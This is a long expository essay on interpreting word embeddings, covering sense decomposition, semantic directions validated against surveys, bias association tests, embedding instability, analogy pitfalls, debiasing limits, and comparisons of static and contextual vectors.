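Arora and colleagues' proof uses the same kind of model as their earlier work on analogies, in which writers pick words that suit a slowly drifting topic. They derive from this model that you can get a word's vector by averaging the vectors of the words around it, over all its occurrences, and multiplying the result by a matrix that is the same for every word. If 80% of the occurrences of *bank* are about money, those contexts contribute 80% of the average, and multiplying by the matrix keeps these proportions.

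Suppose the two sense vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The vector for *bank* is then (0.8, 0.2), with a cosine of 0.97 to the money sense and 0.24 to the river sense. In a text where the senses are equally common, both cosines would be 0.71, even though neither sense had changed.

Marking every occurrence by hand would take too long, so Arora and colleagues tested the theory in reverse. They replaced two unrelated words with the same made-up word throughout Wikipedia and trained a vector for it. With ten such pairs, GloVe's vector for the made-up word had an average cosine of 0.91 with the theory's prediction. When they merged 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.77.

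They also tested real words by building a vector for each sense from its definition and example sentences in WordNet. The theory predicts that a word's vector should be close to some combination of its sense vectors. For skip-gram, the average cosine between the word's vector and the nearest such combination was 0.73. In 300 dimensions, combinations of three random vectors would typically reach only about 0.1, so this is good evidence that the word's vector contains its senses. But the combination accounts for only about half of the vector's squared length. The rest could come from poor sense vectors or from something the theory leaves out.

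Recovering the senses is harder, because there are infinitely many ways to split a single vector into parts. Arora and colleagues solve this by making words share parts. The clothing sense of *tie*, for instance, should have something in common with *jacket*. Like Faruqui's team, they look for a set of basic vectors, in this case about 2,000, and allow each word to use at most five.

For *tie*, the words closest to the five parts include *trousers* and *blouse*, *season* and *league*, *goalless* and *equaliser*, *wires* and *cables*, and *operatic* and *soprano*. The last pair is a mistake, and the method often makes one or two per word. Allowing more than five parts doesn't help much, because some of them then get weights too small to distinguish from noise, so rare senses are hard to recover.

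Arora and colleagues also tested how many of a word's senses the method recovers. They gave it a word and 20 lists of related words, each describing one sense, and had it choose the four that belonged to the word. On average, 65% of its choices were right, and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who weren't native speakers of English did about as well. The method's scores also depend on the word's complete vector, which it compared with each list because 2,000 parts are too few to distinguish all the senses of English words.

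### Mixed meanings in shallow and deep networks

Researchers who study deep networks call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, and they regard such units as a major obstacle to understanding a network. Word2vec has the same problem, even though it has only one hidden layer. The vectors for *leukemia* and *wingspan* can both have high numbers in the same position, and the single vector for *tie* can represent both a necktie and a drawn match. A researcher who avoids deep networks because their units mix meanings should therefore have the same worry about word2vec.

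In one respect, the units of a recurrent network are less arbitrary than the positions in a word2vec vector. Word2vec's hidden layer has no non-linear function, so rotating all the model's vectors together doesn't change its predictions. A recurrent network applies tanh to each number separately, so the result depends on the axes. If two units have totals of 1 and 1, tanh turns them into 0.76 and 0.76, a vector of length 1.08. Rotating the totals first gives 1.41 and 0, which tanh turns into 0.89 and 0, a vector of length 0.89. Rotating the hidden state of such a network therefore generally changes its predictions. This gives researchers a better reason to examine individual units in a recurrent network than individual positions in a word2vec vector, though it doesn't guarantee that any particular unit means something.

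## Whether distances and directions can be trusted as measurements

Researchers who use word embeddings usually compare whole vectors rather than single positions, measuring how close two words are or where a word falls on a line between two opposites. Rotating the axes changes neither comparison, so it doesn't matter here that individual positions have no meaning. But a measurement has to be repeatable and reflect what the researcher thinks it reflects, and being able to write down the arithmetic doesn't guarantee either.

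### Three ways to read a set of vectors

The simplest procedure is to list a word's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. Comparing these lists across texts from different periods can show that the word's meaning has changed. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2019) describes a study by Kulkarni and colleagues in which *gay* moved during the twentieth century from near *cheerful* and *frolicsome* to near *lesbian* and *bisexual*.

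A semantic direction runs between two opposites, such as *poor* and *rich*. The researcher subtracts the vector for *poor* from the vector for *rich* and scores any other word by its cosine with the difference. Suppose the vectors, all of length 1, are (0.8, 0.6) for *rich*, (0, 1) for *poor*, (0.6, 0.8) for *opera* and (0.28, 0.96) for *jazz*. The direction is then (0.8, −0.4), and *opera* scores 0.18 on it while *jazz* scores −0.18.

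These scores are differences between similarities. *Opera* has a cosine of 0.96 with *rich* and 0.80 with *poor*, and dividing the difference by the length of the line gives a score of 0.18. A word close to both ends can therefore get the same score as a word unrelated to either.

Association tests apply the same subtraction to groups of words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled theirs on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair up concepts. The researcher picks two groups of target words, such as male and female names, and two groups of attribute words, such as words about careers and words about family. Each target word w gets the score

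s(w) = (average cosine of w with the career words) − (average cosine of w with the family words)

and the size of the effect is

d = (average s of the male names − average s of the female names) / (standard deviation of s over all the names)

### Checking a direction against a survey

Before using semantic directions to study how Americans had understood social class over a century, Kozlowski and colleagues checked whether the directions agreed with what living people say. For class, they took 42 pairs of opposites from thesauri, such as *rich* and *poor* or *opulent* and *indigent*, subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and averaged the differences to get a single direction. They made directions for gender and race in the same way from shorter lists.

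They then asked 398 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, to rate 59 items from 0 to 100. The items included occupations, foods, sports, music genres and first names. One question was how working class or upper class a steak is. Kozlowski and colleagues weighted the answers to match the US population by sex, race and education, and correlated each item's average rating with its position on the line.

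| Vectors | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Google Books 2000–2012 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| word2vec, Google News | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GloVe, web pages | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

A correlation of 0.90 means that the line accounts for 81% of the variation in the ratings, and one of 0.53 means 28%. The line therefore matches the ratings closely for gender in all three models, but only moderately for class. The weaker match for class may be partly because the survey asked about working class and upper class, while the line runs from poor to rich.

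The results for race vary so much from model to model that the method can't be trusted for race without a check. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest several reasons for the low figure in the books, including that converting the text to lower case left them with five pairs of opposites instead of seven, and that the line from *black* to *white* probably picks up associations with color that have nothing to do with race. Because of the low figure, which they could not have predicted from the formula for the line, they left race out of their historical analysis.

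Kozlowski and colleagues also counted how often the Google News vectors ordered two items from the same group, such as two foods, the same way as the survey. They used only pairs whose ratings clearly differed. The vectors agreed with the survey on 85% of these pairs for gender, 75% for class and 69% for race, where guessing would agree on 50%. For the class of occupations, a central subject in sociology, they agreed on only 61%. For race, they agreed on 95% of pairs of first names but 55% of pairs of clothes. People's ratings of the names varied about seven times as much as their ratings of the clothes, so the names probably contribute a good deal to the overall correlation of 0.75.

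For an older comparison, they used a 1958 study in which 30 college students rated 360 words on 20 scales, such as soft to hard and good to bad. They trained word2vec on books from the 1950s, built the same 20 scales as lines, and compared the positions of 349 of the words with the students' ratings. All 20 correlations were positive and statistically significant, and six were above 0.60, including those for kind–cruel, beautiful–ugly and true–false. The match was weaker for scales like rounded–angular, where the students had rated most words near the middle.

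The twenty positive results are not fully independent. When Kozlowski and colleagues analysed the students' ratings, three factors accounted for most of the variation, and the same was true of the vectors' scores. Earlier research on such ratings had identified the main factor as good versus bad. A line for kind–cruel could therefore produce a positive result by measuring little more than whether a word is pleasant.

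The number of word pairs matters too. When Kozlowski and colleagues built a class line from one pair of opposites, it correlated with the survey at only about 0.2 on average. The correlation rose as they added pairs, quickly at first and then more slowly. Shuffling the pairs, so that *rich* was matched with *impoverished* instead of *poor*, for example, made the result only slightly worse. A researcher who relies on a single pair is therefore using a much poorer measure than the line they built from many pairs.

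### Some questions work and others don't

In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (2022), Grand, Blank and colleagues tried semantic directions on a wider range of questions. They ran 52 tests, each pairing a category with a feature, such as animals by size or cities by cost. Most categories had 50 words. About 25 people rated the words in each test. The researchers compared these ratings with GloVe's scores on a line made from three words for each end, such as *large*, *big* and *huge* against *small*, *little* and *tiny*.

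The median correlation was 0.47, and the correlations ranged from −0.15, for cities by cost, to 0.94, for first names by gender. In the median test, the line put 65% of word pairs in the same order as people did. In 32 of the 52 tests, both the correlation and the ordering were better than chance could easily explain.

Disagreement among the raters doesn't account for the failures. When Grand and colleagues split the raters of each test in half, the two halves typically correlated at 0.94. People largely agree on which cities are expensive, but projecting the vectors onto a line doesn't recover that knowledge. Grand and colleagues suggest that writers may express some kinds of knowledge less consistently than others, or leave them out, but they leave the causes to future research.

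They also tested whether the line needs both ends. Using only one end, such as the average of *large*, *big* and *huge*, reduced the median correlation from 0.47 to 0.06. So the plain similarity between *elephant* and *big*, though a precise number, is almost useless as a measure of how big people think elephants are.

An earlier version of the work, *Semantic projection* (2018), gives the angles between the lines. Each feature has three words at each end, which makes nine possible lines. A line typically makes an angle of 57 degrees with the average of the other eight. Lines for different features are almost at right angles, at 84.5 degrees on average, so the nine lines for one feature do have something in common. But the lines from *small* to *big* and from *tiny* to *huge* are far from parallel, which helps explain why a single pair did so badly for Kozlowski and colleagues.

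### What an association test adds

Caliskan and colleagues applied their test to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. They reproduced all ten findings about people that they tested, eight of which came from Implicit Association Tests. Flower names were closer than insect names to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (1.41), and male names were closer to career words, relative to family words, than female names were (1.81).

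These effect sizes are well above 0.8, which usually counts as large in psychology. But the formula divides by the spread of all the target words together, so with groups of equal size the result can't exceed 2. The result also doesn't depend on the absolute size of the difference. If two male names score 0.011 and 0.009 and two female names score −0.009 and −0.011, the effect size is 1.99, and it stays at 1.99 if all four scores are ten times as large. An effect size of 1.81 means that the scores of the two groups of names hardly overlap, but it doesn't show that the association is strong. Caliskan and colleagues also warn that their effect sizes aren't directly comparable to those from human subjects.

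To rule out chance, researchers regroup the target words in every possible way and count how often the difference is bigger than in the original grouping. Sixteen names can form two groups of eight in 12,870 ways. Regrouping can't rule out that some other difference between the groups caused the result. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) cautions that an effect could be an artifact of how the vectors are distributed in the space. For example, Caliskan and colleagues had to drop some African American names because they were too rare in the text. If the remaining ones were also rarer than the European American names, and rarity affects where vectors lie, regrouping the names wouldn't reveal the problem. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also recommends caution, because Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the association test systematically overestimates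 bias.

Comparison with outside facts gives better evidence. Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupations by how much closer they were to female words than to male words. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in US labor statistics for 2015. For first names that both men and women have, the correlation with census figures was 0.84.

This is strong evidence that the scores aren't noise, but it doesn't establish what they mean. An occupation may be close to female words because writers hold a stereotype about it, or because they often mention women who do the job. Caliskan and colleagues treat the result for occupations as accurate information about the world and the result for careers and family as a stereotype, although they calculate the two in nearly the same way. They need knowledge from outside the model to tell which is which.

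Kozlowski and colleagues found a case where using the vectors to measure whether men or women had more money would give the wrong answer. In American books throughout the twentieth century, words associated with wealth leaned slightly feminine, though men earned and owned more. In the first decade of the century, the nouns nearest the rich end of the line included *perfume*, *jewels* and *gems*. They explain this with Thorstein Veblen's theory that rich men displayed their wealth through their wives and daughters.

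### Neighbours that change

Training the same embedding model twice on the same text can give a word different nearest neighbours. In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) defined a word's stability as the share of its ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. They trained word2vec three times on New York Times articles about the arts, changing only the random starting numbers. For *international*, the three pairs of models shared three, four and five of the ten neighbours, an average stability of 40%. Only *metropolitan* and *national* appeared in all three lists.

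"Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings" (Wendlandt et al., 2018) compared 2,521 words across seven collections of text and three embedding methods, and used a regression to study what makes a word stable. Frequency explained less than expected. Words that occurred 100 to 200 times were often unstable, and words of medium frequency varied greatly in stability. Numerals tended to be more stable than verbs or nouns. So did words that first appeared early in the training text, which has nothing to do with their meaning. But the whole regression accounted for only 30% of the variation in stability, and leaving out position in the text reduced this by just one percentage point.

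The arts collection had only about 690,000 words, whereas word2vec's inventors trained it on billions, so 40% is not a typical figure for large models. The changes can also look worse than they are. One list for *international* has *philadelphia* and *folk* where another has *chicago* and *whitney*, but both plainly reflect articles about museums and performing companies. A researcher could conclude from any of the lists that the word belongs with cultural institutions, but an argument based on *philadelphia* would not hold across all of them.

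Other experiments have found instability too. *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* (2020) lists six studies that found large differences in neighbours between models trained under different settings. According to *Understanding the Stability of Medical Concept Embeddings* (2019), several studies found that a small collection about one topic gives more stable vectors than a large general one. Sivaraman and colleagues found that larger collections of COVID-19 papers gave more stable vectors, but those papers were all on one subject, so stability probably depends on how often and how consistently the texts use a word.

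Training again on the same text measures only the randomness of the program. Maria Antoniak and David Mimno also varied the text, in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* (2018). They drew documents at random from a collection, with replacement, until they had a new collection of the same size. Each sample repeated some documents and left out about 37% of the originals. The neighbours changed more between these samples than between repeated runs on the same documents. Antoniak and Mimno advised researchers to average the similarities over many samples rather than rely on a single model.

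The two kinds of variation need different remedies. Calculating the vectors from counts removes the randomness of training, but the vectors still depend on which documents happen to be in the archive. If one long article supplies most of the contexts for *flabby*, the word's vector will mostly reflect that article, even if it is calculated exactly.

Plisiecki argues that unstable neighbours matter mainly when a study depends on neighbour lists or compares different collections. Averaging many words into a direction often evens out the differences, so he recommends testing whether the final measurement is repeatable rather than whether the whole embedding is. This is sensible, and Kozlowski and colleagues had done something like it. They split each decade's text into 20 parts, trained a model on each, and used the spread of the results to put a 90% interval around every estimate.

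Their intervals may still be too narrow. The Google Books data contain yearly counts of five-word sequences, not whole books, so the 20 parts couldn't be separate sets of books. A phrase from a much-reprinted novel could appear in every part, and the models would then give similar results for it because they shared a source.

### Analogies that exclude the obvious answer

Much of the appeal of semantic directions comes from analogies. Kozlowski and colleagues introduce their method with the example of *king* minus *man* plus *woman*. If the result is *queen*, the step from *man* to *woman* seems to be a gender direction that works anywhere in the space. However, the usual program excludes *king*, *man* and *woman* as answers.

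A made-up example shows how much this rule can matter. Let *man* be (1, 1), *woman* (1, 2), *king* (5, 0) and *queen* (5, 3). Then *king* − *man* + *woman* gives (5, 1), which has a cosine of 0.98 with *king* and 0.94 with *queen*. The nearest word is *king*, but the program must skip it and returns *queen*. The step from *man* to *woman* did not change the answer, because *queen* was already the nearest neighbour of *king* among the remaining words.

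Tal Linzen pointed out this problem in *Issues in Evaluating Semantic Spaces Using Word Analogies* (2016) and compared the method with simpler ones, such as ignoring the first two words and taking the nearest neighbour of the third. *Second-Order Word Embeddings from Nearest Neighbor Topological Features* (2017) summarizes the result as showing that many successes on such tasks depended more on which words were neighbours than on consistent steps between them. Anna Rogers, Aleksandr Drozd and Bofang Li found in 2017 that the method works best when the correct answer is close to the words in the question, and badly when it is further away.

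The rule also affected claims about bias. A well-known 2016 paper by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues is titled *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?* In *Fair Is Better than Sensational* (2020), Malvina Nissim, Rik van Noord and Rob van der Goot pointed out that a program can't give the unbiased answer if it can't repeat a word from the question. When asked to complete "*man* is to *doctor* as *woman* is to", it has to return something other than *doctor*. When they lifted the restriction, it returned *doctor*.

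None of this shows that the vectors are free of bias, because neither Caliskan and colleagues' test nor their comparison with labor statistics uses analogies. A semantic direction can also be useful even if analogies fail. An analogy requires one pair of words to predict the exact position of a fourth word, whereas Kozlowski and colleagues average many pairs and only need the resulting line to put words in roughly the right order. The survey is evidence that the line does this for gender, and the famous analogies add very little to that evidence.

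### Bias that survives its removal

Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed a way to remove gender bias. They find a gender direction. For each word that should be neutral, such as *nurse*, they subtract the part of its vector that lies along that direction, so the word's score on it becomes zero.

Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg tested the result in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). They took the 500 most masculine and 500 most feminine words according to the original vectors, excluding words that are gendered by definition. They gave the corrected vectors to a program that sorts words into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the original split for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction. With another method, which tries to confine gender to one position in the vector during training, the match was 85.6%.

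The subtraction had worked as designed, but it removed only one direction out of 300. *Nurse* was no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it was still close to *receptionist* and *caregiver*, which had also leaned feminine. Words that appear in similar contexts stay close together in the remaining directions.

A score of zero therefore doesn't prove there is no association. A sociologist who finds *nurse* in the middle of a gender line can't conclude that the texts treat nursing as neutral. A misleading zero is less likely in an uncorrected model, because the line and the groups usually agree. Kozlowski and colleagues see little reason to correct a model whose biases are what they want to study. But a line can only detect biases that its maker thought to test for. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an American expert who might never think to test for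 discrimination by caste. Its program searches the vectors for biases without being told which groups to compare. In a survey, people said the biases it found were largely consistent with human stereotypes.

### Change over time

The risk of measuring the model instead of the texts is greatest when researchers compare models from different periods. In 2016, William Hamilton, Jure Leskovec and Dan Jurafsky measured how far words had moved between decades and proposed two laws, that common words change meaning more slowly and that words with several meanings change faster. Kozlowski and colleagues cite both as findings about language.

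In *Outta Control* (2017), Haim Dubossarsky, Daphna Weinshall and Eitan Grossman checked these laws by shuffling texts from all periods together and dividing them into artificial decades, between which no word could have changed its meaning. Any law that still appeared had to come from the method. The link with frequency was largely such an artifact, and the link with multiple meanings was largely a by-product of frequency. A third proposed law, that typical members of a category change less than unusual ones, held up but was much weaker than earlier research had claimed.

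A rare word has few contexts in each decade, so its vector is noisier, and two noisy vectors differ even if the word's meaning stays the same. *Word Embeddings* (2020) treats each trained model as a random draw and defines a word's instability as the average distance between its positions in repeated draws. A word has to move further than that before anyone can say its meaning has changed.

Kozlowski and colleagues' main historical finding is that education became more closely associated with wealth over the twentieth century. In books from the start of the century, the line from uneducated to educated pointed only slightly towards wealth. By the 1990s, it was more closely aligned with wealth than were any of the other five lines they compared, including those for status and cultivated taste. When they held cultivated taste constant, education was weakly associated with poverty in the first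 half of the century and strongly with wealth by the end.

Noise of the kind Dubossarsky and colleagues exposed would blur such a trend, not produce a steady rise in one line and little movement in the others. But the pattern could have other causes. The mix of books in Google's collection may have shifted, and the line itself changed slightly because Kozlowski and colleagues left out any pair of opposites that didn't occur in a given decade, so *penurious* dropped out and *underprivileged* came in. Shuffling the decades would not reveal either problem.

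Kozlowski and colleagues openly report results that they can't explain. On a line from worker to owner, *patient* and *expectancy* were among the words nearest the worker end in the 1980s and 1990s. They warn that one can always find an explanation for such a result, for example that society had begun to recognize workers' illnesses, and that the explanation may rest on a statistical fluke.

### Following a result back to the documents

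A better way to settle such questions is to find the texts responsible. Marc-Etienne Brunet and colleagues showed how to do this for association tests in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2019). GloVe learns from a table of co-occurrence counts, so removing a document means subtracting its counts from the table. Without retraining the model, they estimate how this would shift the vectors, and use that to estimate how much the document adds to the measured bias. They can then rank all the documents by how much they add.

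They tested the ranking on Wikipedia and New York Times articles by removing documents and retraining the embeddings, and the measured bias changed much as they had predicted. A sociologist could use the same method to find out whether *obese* leans feminine because of hundreds of ordinary news stories or because of one weekly column on dieting. Reading the top-ranked articles would also help show whether they express a stereotype or report on a group of patients.

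This is an advantage of a model that learns from counts. Researchers have applied similar estimates to deep networks, where they tend to be less accurate. But the method needs the documents, so nobody can trace *expectancy* to particular books in data that contain only five-word sequences, or trace anything in the Google News vectors without the articles.

### The texts, the model and the meaning

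Understanding a model is different from understanding the texts it was trained on. Kozlowski and colleagues could check their directions against a survey without knowing why training produces them. Even a perfect measurement of the texts might not accurately describe the culture behind them. People who publish books are not a random sample of Americans, so Kozlowski and colleagues limit their conclusions to a "literary public". They also note that writers may emphasize or hide associations on purpose.

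The size of that step depends on what one means by meaning. Arseniev-Koehler distinguishes two readings of the distributional hypothesis. The weaker reading is that a word's meaning, whatever that may be, merely correlates with how people use the word, which makes the vectors a measuring tool. The stronger reading is that the pattern of use is the meaning, and that people learn it from language. The stronger reading is harder to defend for words that people also connect to things outside language. In one experiment that Arseniev-Koehler describes, word2vec placed *apple* nearest to *pear*, *fruit* and *berry*, while a version that also learned from sounds placed it nearest to *bite*, *snack* and *chips*. People have both sets of associations, but the model trained only on text found just the first.

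Measuring words on a line between opposites adds another assumption, because a word on a line from good to evil can't become more good without becoming less evil, whatever the texts contain. Arseniev-Koehler notes that morality may have several separate scales, such as care and harm or sanctity and degradation, and that some opposites, such as dead and alive, have nothing in between. Gender, the standard example, may fit between two poles unusually neatly in language, so the high correlations for gender in all these studies are poor evidence that an untested direction is accurate.

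Kozlowski and colleagues mention the black-box objection as a caveat. They write that more complex models may be more sensitive but may also "diminish the researcher's understanding of how the model is generated" and of its likely distortions. Their own best evidence doesn't depend on that understanding, because researchers can use a survey to test any model that gives words a score. Grand and colleagues also ran their tests on two deep models, ELMo and BERT. The shallow model's advantage is more practical, since it takes little compute to train and the intervals for ten decades required 200 models.

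## What shallow embeddings leave out

The surveys and labor statistics that support semantic directions all concern single words. To study a sentence or a document with word2vec, a researcher has to combine the vectors of its words, usually by adding or averaging them. Neither operation depends on word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector.

A recurrent network can distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". In the one-number network from the earlier example, if *dog* is 1, *man* is −1 and *bites* is 0.2, the state ends at −0.43 after the first sentence and at 0.60 after the second.

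Static vectors also ignore context. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the vector for *bank* "a weird blend of the two" senses. Sparse coding can recover some of a word's senses, but it can't identify which one a particular sentence uses.

Other properties also depend on the sentence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the examples of *bad* in "Not too bad actually" and *idiot* in a sentence about someone who was joking. The sentence "The world is flat" is false, but none of its words is false by itself.

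### A complete explanation of a wrong answer

Adding up word vectors has one real advantage. Suppose a linear classifier decides whether a review is positive. It has a list of weights b, one for each position in the vectors, and it multiplies them by the sum of the word vectors:

score = b·(v_1 + v_2 + ... + v_n) = b·v_1 + b·v_2 + ... + b·v_n

Each word therefore contributes b·v, and the contributions add up exactly to the score. LIME, by contrast, only approximates the model it explains.

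This also avoids the problem that nobody knows what the 217th number in a vector measures. The classifier's 300 weights can't be interpreted individually, but together they give each word a single score, which stays the same if someone rotates the axes of b and v together. A researcher can sort the whole vocabulary by this score. When Suresh and colleagues ranked words this way for biased language, averaging over the topics of Wikipedia articles, *impressive*, *finest* and *superb* came near the top, and words like *convened* and *grams* came near the bottom.

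A classifier's answer can be fully explained and still be wrong. Suppose a classifier adds up a score for each word, and *not* contributes −0.2 while *good* contributes 1.1 (the numbers are invented). "Not good" then scores 0.9, so the classifier wrongly labels it positive. The explanation is still faithful, because the classifier used only those two numbers.

Better training can't make a model handle negation if it scores a phrase by adding up a number for each word. *Good* should score higher than *bad*, and "not good" should score lower than "not bad", but adding the same number for *not* to both words can't reverse their order. A phrase made from these words is negative when it contains exactly one of *not* and *bad*. This is the exclusive-or problem, which Minsky and Papert proved a single unit can't solve.

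The explanation is still useful, because anyone who sees the two numbers can tell that the classifier ignored the negation. One remedy that keeps the explanation complete is to give "not good" its own vector. But "not a very good" would then need another vector, and *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (Gupta and Jaggi, 2021) points out that this approach doesn't scale to longer contexts.

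### How much context adds in practice

For some tasks the loss is small. Suresh and colleagues tested how often a model could tell which of two versions of a Wikipedia article was more biased. Their static vectors came from fastText, a close relative of word2vec, and their contextual ones from Longformer, a transformer for long documents. The simpler version of their model applies the same weights to every article, while the other uses weights that depend on the article's topic.

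| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Counting words on Wikipedia's list of words to watch | 63.4% |
| Static vectors, same weights for every article | 75.3% |
| Static vectors, weights that depend on the topic | 76.8% |
| Contextual vectors, same weights for every article | 74.4% |
| Contextual vectors, weights that depend on the topic | 77.6% |
| BERT trained further to score sentences | 76.0% |

Contextual vectors improved the better version by less than one percentage point and made the simpler version slightly worse. This is probably because editors often remove bias by replacing individual words. Suresh and colleagues didn't train Longformer further for this task, though doing so might have improved its results.

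Letting the weights depend on the topic already gives up some simplicity, because a word no longer contributes the same amount in every article. *Poorly* scores 324 in an article about a baseball player and 31 in an article about hydrogen storage, where it describes how something burns.

The static version still can't distinguish between uses of the same word. An article about a death metal band mentions recording "without a guitar amp" and then calls the album "without a doubt" the most brutal ever made without a drumkit. Only the second *without* belongs to a biased phrase, but the static model has to give all three the same contribution. It missed the phrase and wrongly picked out *amp*, while the contextual model found the phrase.

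Gupta and Jaggi compared skip-gram vectors with BERT on six classification tasks. Skip-gram averaged 76.8% accuracy and BERT 85.7%, and the gap was wider on film reviews, at 75.2% and 87.4%. But BERT had an extra advantage, because Gupta and Jaggi also adjusted its own weights for each task. Two transformers that they did not adjust, one based on BERT and one on its successor RoBERTa, averaged 79.1% and 82.1%. Much of the gap may therefore come from this adjustment rather than from context.

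### The same vectors in a deep network

The complete explanation comes from adding up the word scores rather than from the word vectors themselves, so it disappears when the same vectors feed a deep network. For example, suppose the classifier also has a hidden unit that outputs 1 only when *not* and *good* occur together, with a weight of −2. "Not good" now scores −0.2 + 1.1 − 2 = −1.1, which is correctly negative.

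It is now unclear how much *good* contributes. By itself it scores 1.1, but deleting it from "not good" raises the score from −1.1 to −0.2, so its effect there is −0.9. Deleting *not* instead raises the score from −1.1 to 1.1, an effect of −2.2. The two effects add up to −3.1, although the score is only −1.1. An analyst can choose a rule for dividing the extra −2 between the words, but the network doesn't determine which rule is right.

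Gupta and Jaggi's classifier for static vectors works somewhat like this. It has 100 filters that each cover three consecutive words, and it keeps each filter's highest value in the sentence. It can learn to recognize "not very good", but no word contributes a fixed amount to the result. The same is true if someone feeds word2vec vectors into a recurrent network, which can learn to let *not* change the effect of later words. Using a shallow embedding in such a network does not give the researcher a complete explanation of its output.

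### Reducing a deep model to one vector per word

A contextual model has no single vector for *bank*, so we can't directly measure how similar *bank* is to *loan* in general. In *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) created a single vector for each word by running many sentences containing it through a model such as BERT and averaging the vectors from each occurrence. If BERT had split the word into pieces, they first averaged the pieces' vectors. Giving the model the word alone worked much worse, probably because it had hardly ever processed a word outside a sentence.

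Gupta and Jaggi train a new table of word vectors instead. They start from the version of word2vec that predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. They replace that average with the average of BERT's contextual vectors for the words in the sentence. BERT's input is only that sentence in one variant and the whole paragraph in the other. Word order can then affect each word's learned vector, though the result is still one vector per word.

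The table shows how well the vectors' similarities match human ratings, where 1 means both rank the word pairs in the same order. SimLex-999 rates words by how alike they are in meaning, so *car* and *automobile* should score high and *car* and *road* low. In WordSim-353, words that are merely related can also score high.

| Study | Vectors | SimLex-999 | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | word2vec | 0.44 | 0.68 |
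| Bommasani and colleagues | GloVe | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Averages from BERT, 24 layers | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Gupta and Jaggi | Skip-gram | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Gupta and Jaggi | Averages from BERT, 12 layers | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Gupta and Jaggi | Trained with BERT, 12 layers | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Averaging contextual vectors clearly helps with similarity in meaning, but its overall benefit is less clear. Across five tests, Gupta and Jaggi's skip-gram vectors had a mean score of 0.541 and the averaged BERT vectors 0.543, although Gupta and Jaggi had tuned skip-gram's settings on these same tests. Their own method reached 0.603 without tuning. Bommasani and colleagues also found that averaged vectors from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, didn't reliably beat word2vec. Bommasani and colleagues had no theoretical explanation for why learning contextual vectors first and then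 averaging them should help.

Averaging removes most of what makes the deep model different. *One Word Is Not Enough* (Ranjan, 2025) reports Kawin Ethayarajh's 2019 finding that a static vector can account for less than 5% of the variation in BERT's contextual vectors. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that it is "unclear what information is lost" and that nobody has established how well the averages represent the original model.

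The averages can also give contradictory results. Bommasani and colleagues measured gender bias in the vectors for professions in two ways. The 24-layer GPT-2 scored far higher than word2vec on the first measure, which averages the cosines between professions and gendered words (0.85 against 0.24), but far lower on the second, which compares the cosines for male and female words (0.014 against 0.075). If all of a model's vectors point in roughly the same direction, the first measure will be high and the second low, whatever the model has learned about gender. The results also changed from layer to layer.

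Reduced vectors from BERT look like word2vec's, but nobody can calculate them from a table of how often words occur together, or subtract one document's counts to see how the vectors change. They also carry associations from BERT's training texts. A researcher who uses them loses the context of each sentence, as with word2vec, and still can't explain how the vectors came about.

### Which vectors describe words better

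Losing context may not matter to someone who wants a summary of how people use a word. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) compares static vectors to a word's general meaning and contextual vectors to its meaning on a particular occasion. Philosophers disagree about how these two kinds of meaning are related. Some think each use enriches a minimal core of meaning, while others doubt that words need a stored meaning at all.

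In *Type- and Token-based Word Embeddings in the Digital Humanities*, Ehrmanntraut, Hagen and colleagues (2021) compared static and contextual vectors as descriptions of the words in a collection of texts, using new German tests they created. They found static vectors "on par" with contextual ones for word similarity. They argue that research on static embeddings, which they say basically stopped after 2019, should continue.

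Newer comparisons give less even results. Ranjan tested seven recent models that turn texts into vectors, trying eight ways of presenting each word, such as writing "meaning:" before it. On MEN, which tests how related words are, word2vec scored 0.74 and the best deep model 0.86. On SimLex-999, which tests how similar they are, the scores were 0.44 and 0.69. The comparison somewhat favors the deep models, because Ranjan reports the best of the eight presentations for each test. But the larger gap on SimLex-999 is plausible, since words that occur together are often related without being alike. Ferret (2021), in *Using Distributional Principles for the Semantic Study of Contextual Language Models*, likewise found that BERT and an earlier contextual model, ELMo, captured similarity more than relatedness.

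Word2vec scores low on SimLex-999, and much of what it lacks there is information about how words are related. A static vector can hold that information if it comes from another source. Numberbatch, a static embedding that also uses a database of relations between words, scored 0.64 on the same test, so having only one vector per word doesn't explain word2vec's low score.

*Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models don't always produce better word vectors. On analogies, an embedding model from OpenAI got 41% right, GloVe 35%, word2vec 32% and Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, only 5%. But the study gave the models single words without context. In Ranjan's tests, one model's score on MEN rose from 0.10 to 0.83 when the word came with a short instruction, so Llama's low score may reflect the unusual input more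 than what it has learned.

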